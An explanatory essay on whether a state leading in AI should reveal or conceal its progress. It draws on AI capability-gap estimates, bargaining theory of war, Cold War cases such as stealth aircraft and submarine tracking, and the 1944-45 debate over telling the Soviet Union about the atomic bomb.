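# Whether a state leading in AI should reveal or conceal its progress

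## What does it mean to reveal or conceal an AI lead?

An AI lead is the margin by which one state's best AI systems, including unreleased ones, exceed a rival's. Analysts measure it by capability, usually with test scores, or by how many months the rival needs to catch up. The leading state has some choice about what the rival learns. It can show what it has, to discourage the rival from competing or attacking. It can open its work to inspection, so that the rival feels less threatened. Or it can hide the lead, so that the rival has no reason to act. The best choice depends partly on facts about the rival that the leader may not know.

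The United States faced a mild form of this choice in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, because of safety and national security concerns. Meanwhile, people in Silicon Valley praised GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that matched an earlier Anthropic model at carrying out tasks on its own.

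The press already had the names of the two Anthropic models, so their existence was no secret. In a harder, hypothetical case, a company in the leading state has finished a model nine months ahead of anything the public can use, and the model finds flaws in military software that human experts miss. The company and a few officials know this, but the rival government is guessing. If the leading state reveals the model, the rival may give up the race, or it may double its spending and send spies. If the leading state conceals it, the rival may stay calm, or it may imagine something worse than the truth.

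### What there is to reveal, and to whom

A state can reveal some things about its AI while concealing others. The most visible are inputs such as chips, data centers and electricity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Those figures are public, but it is harder to tell how much they reveal about the models themselves. A state can show its capabilities, meaning what its systems can do, through test scores, a demonstration or a product on sale. Its methods include the algorithms, the training data and the techniques that made an experiment work. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The state's intentions, meaning what it plans to do with its AI, are the hardest to show, because promises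 are easy to make and the same model can serve a hospital or an air force.

A state practices selective disclosure when it deliberately reveals some facts about its AI progress and hides others. It might publish the size of its data centers and say nothing about its models, or demonstrate a capability and keep the method secret.

A developer can show what a model does without giving others the means to copy it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took these two steps twelve days apart in the autumn of 2026. On October 23 it began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Outsiders could test the model immediately, and the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score, but they could not yet download it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging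 Face now offers all 2.8 trillion parameters for download, with commands for running them. A company can stop selling access to a model but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users of such open-weight models can also remove the safety controls, which users of Claude or ChatGPT cannot do directly.

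Showing what a model can do, however, can also pass some of that ability on. A rival with ordinary paid access can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models; Z.ai did not respond to Axios about this. If the researchers were right, selling access to the American models revealed their abilities and also passed some of them on. A private demonstration for a few foreign officials would pass on far less.

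A state that advertised its AI lead by publishing fixes for software flaws its model had found would also reveal those flaws, which attackers could exploit until everyone had updated. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a test using security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

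Who learns of a state's AI lead matters as much as what they learn, because a rival government, an allied government and the state's own public want different things from the news. Allies want to know what help they can count on, but each ally told the secret is another possible source of leaks. The public includes people who defend hospitals and banks from cyberattacks. One security researcher told Axios anonymously that studying frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) helps anticipate new threats, and worried that restricting access would leave defenders with fewer ways to do so. A public announcement reaches all these audiences at once, so a state that wants to alarm a rival's generals without alarming its own voters needs another channel.

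### Five courses

Take the nine-month model again. The leaders have roughly five courses open to them.

The first is public display. The company publishes the test results, or the government stages a demonstration in which the model breaks into a test network while outside experts watch. The rival's leaders learn of the lead, and so do its journalists, whose coverage may push the leaders to respond.

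Under private notification, officials tell the rival government about the lead through a diplomatic channel and perhaps let a few of its experts try the model. This spares the rival public humiliation and leaves it room to back down. But the rival can easily dismiss a private claim as a bluff when no independent tester has confirmed it.

A government can also choose deliberate ambiguity, neither confirming nor denying, as Israel has long done about its nuclear weapons. This works only if the rival already suspects something. If the rival doesn't suspect that the nine-month model exists, an official who declines to comment on it draws the rival's attention to it.

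Concealment means hiding a model's existence. Its developer keeps using the model in its own work, a practice known as internal deployment, and doesn't tell outsiders about it. This doesn't require lying, because a rival that hasn't been told about the model will base its plans on outdated information about the most advanced AI.

Active understatement goes further and gives the rival a false picture. The leader might present a weaker model as its best, make the strong one fail tests on purpose, or let stories circulate about delays that never happened. Being discovered hurts the leader more here than under plain concealment, because a government that has lied about being weak will find it harder to be believed later, when it truthfully says that it means no harm.

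A released model can be less capable than what its maker could build. Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The limit was reported in the press, so it misled nobody. If Moonshot had kept it secret, foreign testers might have mistaken the model's weak hacking performance for the best the company could do.

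A government can easily combine these courses, for example by boasting about its chips, briefing two allies on its model and understating its hacking ability. Concealing is easier to reverse than revealing, because a government can show a hidden model later but can't make a rival forget a demonstration. That is a reason to wait. But secrets leak, and a rival that discovers a hidden lead also learns that the government was hiding it.

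### What the leader wants and what it fears

Deterrence is dissuading an opponent from acting by making the act look likely to fail or to do the opponent more harm than good. Nuclear powers keep missile submarines at sea to deter attack, because an attacker cannot hope to destroy them all and so must expect retaliation. In AI, a state might try to deter rivals from attacking, or from racing at all.

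Reassurance means convincing an opponent that it will not be harmed if it holds back. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its intermediate-range missiles, which gave each government more assurance than a speech could have. A leader usually needs both deterrence and reassurance, but the two can conflict, because a demonstration that persuades a rival that attack is hopeless may also persuade it that the leader is about to become dangerous.

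The leader fears interference, which can take the form of sabotage or preventive attack. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's program, usually done in secret. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel carried one out in 1981, when its aircraft bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet begun operating. Stuxnet fits both definitions, since "preventive" describes an attack's motive and sabotage is one method of carrying it out. Some writers propose a deterrence regime based on the threat of sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

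The fear of preventive attack rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome any rival's resistance. An AI system that could find and disable all of a rival's nuclear forces before they launched would provide one. Discussions of this possibility often assume superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal writes that many leaders of AI companies expect the steady gains from larger models and more computing power to continue, and that if they do, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more skeptical. A rival that thinks the leader is nine months from something irreversible has a motive to strike first, but one that expects AI to keep improving gradually can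 tolerate being nine months behind, as it might in any other industry.

### Whose lead is it?

In the United States, companies hold the AI lead rather than the government, which makes it awkward to talk about what a "state" reveals. The federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The years don't quite match and the federal figure omits military spending, but the gap is enormous. Segal argues that the leading companies also understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch the government unprepared. A president would have to learn that the nine-month model exists before deciding whether to hide it.

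Most American disclosures are therefore decisions by companies, which disclose to attract customers, investors and recruits. Officials can press a company, as the debate over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but the relationship is strained. In a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk even while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. A strategy of national concealment would need the steady cooperation of companies like Anthropic, or the power to compel it.

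In China, too, companies build the leading models, but many of them publish their weights. The reasons look largely commercial. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and within three days had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) presents this as a way for Moonshot to compete with American developers that keep their weights private. Other Chinese models stay closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists as available only through the company's own service. Published models also don't show what the Chinese military is doing with AI, and Segal describes a decade-long Chinese plan to speed this kind of civilian technology to the armed forces. Foreign governments may therefore mistake companies'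 commercial decisions, whether Chinese openness or American secrecy, for deliberate national policy.

### How large is the public lead?

The United States leads on all the broad public measures from late 2026, but the size of its lead varies between them. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. That comparison includes models up to December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This lag is only a proxy for the national gap, since American companies publish some weights too, but the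 strongest open-weight model is Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 on the index Raschka used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends heavily on the date to which it is measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. Measured to October 23, when Moonshot first sold access to the model, the lag is 52 days.

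The choice of test matters even more. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its main index, and Willison counted only one model above it, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis then revised the index with harder science and software tasks and more private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that Kimi scores 47 on the new version, against 65 for Fable 5.2, and ranks twelfth. New American releases explain part of the fall in rank, but 祁 thinks the revised tests also exposed a gap that the older ones had missed. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, offers some support for this. It put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones.

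Estimates also differ on hacking skill, which a rival's military might care about most. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, puts GLM-5.3 well behind the closed frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with an American model from February in cyber skills and with one from December 2025 in overall ability, which implies lags of four and six months.

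Measuring a lead in months also leaves out where the rival's capability comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Their question is what would happen if American companies slowed down, but the division also matters for secrecy. If the follower has been learning from the leader's public models, a leader that stops releasing them hides its lead and may also lengthen it.

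All these numbers compare public models, while an AI lead by definition includes the unreleased ones. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The correction is simple to state:

real lead = public lag + months the leader holds its models back − months the rival holds its models back

If a rival's public models trail the leader's by three months, but the leader waits four months to release a model and the rival waits one, the real lead is six months. If the two delays are swapped, the real lead is zero. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese might well have private models that are "really, really good," and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise.

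## When do states show a secret military strength, and when do they hide it?

A government with an unreleased AI model has a strength that its rival can't see. Political scientists have studied hidden strengths for decades, mostly with submarines, aircraft and armies in mind, and they usually begin by asking why governments fight wars at all. War destroys lives and money, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting.

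### Why a strong state can't simply say that it is strong

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders go to war. One is private information, which each state has about its own strength and resolve and has reasons to misstate. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state can't credibly promise to keep a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. Commitment problems explain most preventive attacks.

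A hypothetical example shows how private information can cause a war. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. A has a secret weapon that gives it a 70% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 60 to A (70 minus 10) and 20 to B (30 minus 10), so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80. But B doesn't know about the weapon and puts A's chances at only 40%. B therefore expects to get 50 from a war and won't concede more than 50, while A won't accept less than 60, so they fight. The bargain fails because B underestimates A's chances by 30 points, while the combined costs of war leave a range of only 20 for compromise.

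A state with a secret weapon could tell its rival about it, but it would make the same claim if it had no weapon, since a frightened rival would give up more territory. If the state proves its claim, the rival may learn how to defeat the weapon. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that might have helped them defeat the plan.

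In most models of a crisis, a strong state struggles to convince its rival that it is strong. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) presents a model in which the strong state may prefer to seem weak, because a rival that underestimates it will prepare badly. The strong state then bargains as a weak one would, accepting a worse deal or a higher risk of war in exchange for better odds if war comes. For example, Chinese troops entered the Korean War by crossing into Korea secretly in October 1950, which helped them surprise the American-led forces but also gave the American commanders less reason to stop advancing towards the Chinese border.

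The discussion so far has assumed that the state already has a secret weapon. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask why states arm in secret when doing so may lead to a war that neither side wants. If a rival were sure that a state had armed heavily, it would offer generous terms, and the state could save money by secretly not buying the arms and still get those terms. If the rival were sure that the state had not armed, it would offer very little, and the state would gain by arming in secret. Neither certainty can last, so states keep each other uncertain about their strength and sometimes misjudge it.

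*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as more dangerous than private information. If that is right, a leading state that told the whole truth about its AI lead, and was believed, would remove only the smaller danger.

### Two conditions for revealing

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) define a clandestine capability as one that loses much of its military value once the opponent knows enough to counter it. Unlike a new tank, a method for switching off an enemy's missiles may stop working once the enemy learns about it, because the enemy can repair the weakness it exploits.

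A state that keeps a military capability secret can't use it to deter rivals, because they will plan as though it didn't exist. *Invisible Stop Signs* (LaMonica, 2021) gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships harassed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. But demonstrating the capability may teach rivals how to defend against it. Announcing it without proof is little better than hiding it, because Green and Long expect rivals to call it a bluff (*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, 2017).

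Before Green and Long, scholars had mostly concluded that states should hide secret military capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for instance, saw little use in revealing a new capability in peacetime, when its owner could save it for a war. Green and Long accept much of this argument for wartime, when a state will simply use what it has. They also doubt the value of revealing a capability in a crisis. Long explained why on an episode of the *International Security* podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A rival that backs down over a piece of territory can repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and return two years later. The state that revealed its secret has then gained only a two-year delay, unless it has made the political gain last, for example by settling the dispute.

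Green and Long think long-term peacetime competition is different because revealing a capability can change what the rival builds and attempts over many years. The choice then depends on whether the capability is unique and how well the rival can respond. A state can risk losing a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job or could develop a replacement. The rival may need anywhere from an afternoon to decades to repair a weakness. Green and Long therefore expect states to reveal capabilities that they can replace and that the rival will struggle to counter, and to guard most closely those that are unique and easy to counter. The other combinations are harder to predict. A state might still reveal a unique capability if it trusted its estimate that the rival needed twenty years to respond, but such estimates can be badly wrong.

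### Submarines, radio intercepts and a jamming program

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was good at this and said little about it. It had two reasons for secrecy. Long said on the podcast that Washington believed that the tracking gave it warning of a major war that it could get in few other ways, and that the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily.

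John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, led a spy ring that passed the secret to Moscow anyway. The leak ended only when the FBI arrested him in 1985. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010) describes it as the biggest espionage leak in the Navy's history. The Soviets built missiles with much longer ranges and moved their submarines closer to home to protect them. The United States needed years to regain part of the advantage it had lost.

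By the 1980s it had done so, and this time admirals described the Navy's abilities in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build quiet submarines, however much the Soviets knew. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb. The United States thus went from hiding a capability to advertising it as its estimate of the Soviets' ability to respond changed. Long thinks the later openness was fairly effective.

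The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A Center for Naval Analyses memorandum, *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), concluded that American statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines. So for much of the quieter period, the United States was open about its aim and hid only how well it could achieve it. Walker was also not the only cause of the Soviet retreat. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, points out that longer-range missiles also let the Soviet navy act on an old preference for defense.

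Their 2017 essay adds two shorter cases. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because it had no substitute and the Soviets could fix the weaknesses cheaply. In 1983, however, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic from the Soviet air defense forces to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its procedures and codes.

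All of this fits the theory, but the sample is small and over-represents secrets that came out. Under the theory, it is a mistake to hide a replaceable capability that a rival could never counter, and historians may not yet have heard of governments that made this mistake.

Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, an exchange with Green and Long, pointed out a separate danger, that the technology itself may spread. A rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and so may other countries that were never the intended audience. A capability can pass both of Green and Long's tests and still be easy to imitate. One can defend the tests by counting imitation as another kind of response and asking how long it would take. Imitating submarine tracking might take decades of work on sonar, crews and undersea listening posts,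 but copying an idea that fits on a few pages could take weeks, and anyone using this defense would then have to concede the objection.

### Stealth aircraft and a staged missile test

Selective disclosure can ease this trade-off. Holmes suggests that a navy could reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) collects similar cases, in which the timing of the disclosure often had little to do with the rival.

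The F-117 was the first aircraft designed to be nearly invisible to radar. The American press reported research on such an aircraft in 1975, almost as soon as the research began. In August 1980, an election year, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had a stealth technology that significantly altered the military balance, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for canceling the B-1 bomber. The government did not acknowledge the aircraft itself until November 1988, just after another election, when the F-117 had been in service for five years. Until then, secrecy limited its use. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used the F-117 against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to expose it.

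The Soviets therefore knew for years that stealth existed without knowing enough to defeat it. According to Green and Long, the Pentagon also fed them misleading details about how it worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found that Soviet knowledge of American programs had helped Moscow anticipate the threat, but found no evidence of a working countermeasure. American intelligence could judge this unusually well because Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer, had been spying for the United States. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air defense budget grew by 8% a year. Mahnken counts this growth as a cost that stealth imposed, though some of it might have happened anyway, since the Soviet Union had always spent heavily on air defense. Using stealth in battle eventually revealed more than any announcement had. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 with missiles in 1999 and reportedly passed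 pieces of it to Russia.

A program that needs a lot of public money is hard to hide from the legislature that pays for it, as the B-2 stealth bomber shows. Its managers ranked security above performance, and secrecy may have added 10–15% to the cost. Even so, the FBI found in 1981 that an engineer had sold information about the bomber's radar to the Soviets. Members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force published the program's total cost. It displayed the first B-2 in November 1988, eight months before the aircraft flew.

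The Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984 involved deception as well as disclosure. The US military was testing whether an interceptor could hit an incoming nuclear warhead. Its managers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the managers removed the explosives but lit up the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor struck it. The Pentagon then dropped the deception program, in part because exposure would have damaged the American reputation for technical superiority. Mahnken cites Soviet leaders who took American missile defense very seriously, but they were reacting to President Reagan's statements and to American technology in general, so it is unknown how much the one rigged test added.

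Mahnken draws five criteria from these cases. Two of them, how fast a rival can counter the capability and how much effort that would take, overlap with Green and Long's second condition. The others are how important the capability is to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how quickly the revealing state can take its next step. A state with a better version almost ready loses little when the rival catches up with the old one. Mahnken also warns against copying Cold War tactics directly. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, so the United States could win a spending contest even when each American move cost more than the Soviet reply. It probably couldn't do that against China.

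### Revealing in the middle of a crisis

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, challenges Green and Long's doubts about crises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, published it in December 2024. The study uses a mathematical model of two states bargaining in a crisis to identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense.

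A much stronger state whose rival has underestimated it can reveal a new weapon as a substitute for military pressure. The rival must notice and understand the revelation, so diplomats may have to explain it. A state can also reveal a weapon to make a rival of similar strength more cautious when that rival's leaders are gambling, perhaps because they feel they are already losing. This requires good intelligence about those leaders. Finally, a state that has performed badly in some other war can show a new weapon to repair its reputation. Jensen and colleagues expected this of Russia, given its losses in Ukraine.

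Jensen and colleagues disagree with Green and Long largely about the value of time. Jensen and colleagues think a pause in which both sides look for a way out is worth giving up a secret, while Long objects that the rival may use the pause to prepare countermeasures. The value of a delay depends on the dispute. Two years would help a lot if the rival's leader is about to retire, but very little if the rival is growing stronger every month. The study supports its results with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, which illustrate the logic but can't show that real leaders follow it. The model also assumes that a revelation corrects a rival's mistake, whereas a frightened rival might take it as a reason to attack sooner.

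### Three AI assets

Green and Long's conditions give different answers for different parts of an AI program.

Suppose first that the leading state's model has found 500 unknown flaws in software that a rival's armed forces use. This is close to Long's own example of a fragile secret, since the rival can close a flaw with a small software update. That favors secrecy, but the state can reveal some flaws if its model keeps finding new ones. A state whose experts need a month to find each flaw should hide them all, while one whose model finds ten a day can reveal one or two as proof. The rival may respond by searching all its military software with its own models, and close hundreds of flaws that the state had not revealed. So the state should keep most of the flaws secret, and reveal a few only if it is confident of finding more.

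Suppose a company has found a way to train equally capable models with a third of the usual computing power. The leader should hide the method, especially if its AI lead rests on that one idea rather than on dozens of small improvements. A strict reading of the second condition would permit disclosure, because the method exploits no weakness that a rival could repair. But Allison and Herzog's concern about diffusion applies, since a competent rival laboratory could adopt the method as soon as it understood it, and its researchers would learn where to look even from a vague announcement that such savings are possible. The leader can still show what the resulting model does, much as the Pentagon let the Soviets know that stealth worked, although wide access to the model would expose it to distillation.

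A large data center keeps its value when a rival knows about it. To match it, the rival needs chips, electricity and construction crews, which take years to assemble, and export controls may prevent it from buying the chips at all. This is the asset most like the mountain that American officials wanted the Soviets to see, and the leader has good reason to publicize its size while keeping its security arrangements secret. But a rival could also sabotage or bomb the site, which takes much less time than building an equal. Revealing data centers is therefore safer for a state that has spread its computing power over many sites than for one that has put most of it in a single place.

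## Should the United States have told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb?

In 1945 the Soviet Union couldn't counter the atomic bomb but could copy it, the danger that Allison and Herzog raised with Green and Long. American and British leaders argued for more than a year over what to tell Joseph Stalin, then their ally against Germany. They often misunderstood each other, because "telling the Russians" could mean admitting that the bomb project existed, explaining what they planned to do with the bomb, or sharing how to make one.

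### Bohr's plan for an early approach

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. British officials told him about the atomic bomb project, and by the end of the year he was in the United States, officially to help with it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, said in a 1964 talk that Bohr had also come because he expected the wartime alliance to collapse and an arms race to follow (Meade, *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2023). Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet government while it was still an ally and before anyone had a bomb.

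Bohr's first step would have disclosed very little. Someone authorized by Roosevelt would ask Stalin what the Soviet attitude would be if the possibilities of nuclear physics, which "in outline are common knowledge," came true. Methods would be disclosed later, within an agreed system of control. The public would hear nothing until the governments had agreed and the bomb worked. In return, Bohr wanted the Soviet Union to accept an "open world," in which no country could hide work that threatened the others.

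Bohr gave two reasons for approaching the Soviet Union early. In 1944 he told Roosevelt that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they discussed what each would concede for the sake of control. This partly answers Fearon's worry that a state's bare word proves nothing, since a state gives something up by opening a laboratory but not by making a promise. Bohr's second reason, which he wrote in March 1945, was that if the United States waited until its preparations were far advanced, the approach might seem like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

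In early 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described these ideas to Roosevelt, who listened with interest. In London that April, Bohr received a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to Russia, and concluded that the Russians were interested in nuclear work. His meeting with Churchill went badly, and Bohr hardly got to speak. He tried again on May 22 in a letter, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published as *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). In it he first reported on the Anglo-American project, then warned of competition between nations. In late August he had a long talk with Roosevelt and left greatly encouraged.

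### Hyde Park and the scientists' reply

Three weeks later Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialed a short note, reproduced in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control, and agreed to treat the matter with "the utmost secrecy." They also agreed that Britain and the United States would go on developing the bomb together after the war. Finally, they called for inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians."

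Oppenheimer thought that the two leaders had badly misunderstood Bohr, who had wanted to tell Stalin, not the world. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, misunderstood him too. Bush met Roosevelt a few days later and noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that he believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would maintain by controlling the bomb. The last point was almost the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Secrecy probably made such mistakes more likely, because the few people who heard the idea could discuss it with hardly anyone.

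Roosevelt didn't show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. After his death, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. They sent a photocopy with a covering note from Churchill, which the State Department published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The published version leaves out the paragraph about Bohr.

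Bush did guess roughly what Roosevelt had agreed to. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated September 25, Bush reported telling Stimson that the president seemed to think Britain and America could keep the bomb to themselves and so control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts of its own and perhaps lead to a clash twenty years later. Stimson shared much of his concern but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to discuss it.

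On September 30 Bush and James Conant, a chemist who helped him oversee the project, sent Stimson an alternative. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed that all countries freely exchange scientific information after the war, under an international body whose inspectors could enter any laboratory, factory or military site. Bush had already told Roosevelt that he favored disclosing almost everything once the war ended or the bomb was in use. Unlike Bohr, Bush and Conant did not propose to tell Stalin beforehand. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the plan to Roosevelt.

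According to his diary, Stimson told Roosevelt on December 31, 1944, that the Russians were spying on the project but had not yet learned anything important. He was troubled about keeping the project from them, but thought the United States should say nothing until it could get something real in exchange.

### What the Interim Committee wanted in return

Harry Truman became president in April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the bomb. Stimson, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), told him that no other country could build one for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly lose its monopoly eventually. In May Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists, to advise on using the bomb and on what to do about it after the war.

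Its members and advisers disagreed about how long the American lead would last. Bush and Conant still wanted free exchange of information within a system of international control. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought that the Soviets would need twenty years and that the monopoly would therefore give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, wanted to build as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. A government has much less reason to bargain if it expects its lead to last twenty years rather than three.

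The committee's notes for May 31 record that General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, asked whether to invite two Russian scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes replied that if the Americans told Stalin anything, even in general terms, he would ask to join the project. This was also a serious objection to Bohr's plan, because admitting that a project exists invites a request to share it, and an open refusal might offend the rival more than silence would. The committee leaned toward Byrnes's view that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow.

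On June 6, Stimson and Truman agreed to tell the Soviets about the bomb only after a successful test, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), an annotated collection of documents. Any later partnership would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Bohr had hoped the Soviets would be open in return for American openness, but Truman and Stimson wanted territory and political influence, which Stalin had stronger reasons to refuse.

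Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed a public disclosure instead. In the Franck Report of June 1945, named after the physicist James Franck, they urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. The world would learn that the bomb existed and what it could do, though not how to make it. The scientists hoped for international control, which they thought would be much harder to achieve if the United States began with a surprise attack on Japan. They expected an arms race to start "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration.

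Oppenheimer and the three other physicists on the Interim Committee's Science Panel disagreed with the Chicago scientists about a demonstration but agreed with them about telling the Soviets. On June 16 the Science Panel (1945) recommended informing Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, before any use of the bomb. The United States would say that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might have them ready during the war, and would ask for suggestions about cooperation. On June 21 the Interim Committee accepted much of this. It advised Truman to tell Stalin that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan, and perhaps to propose later talks.

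### One sentence at Potsdam, then a book

The first atomic test succeeded on July 16, as Truman, Churchill and Stalin gathered at Potsdam. Churchill had long opposed telling the Soviets, but the news changed his mind. Stimson's diary for July 22, in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, records that Churchill now wanted to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Stimson, however, had grown more reluctant to tell the Soviets after seeing them up close, and he advised Truman to go slowly with a police state.

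On July 24 Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force," according to his memoirs, quoted in another State Department *Editor's Note*. Stalin showed no special interest and said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. By his own account, Truman did not call the weapon atomic. He also did not mention control or ask Stalin for anything.

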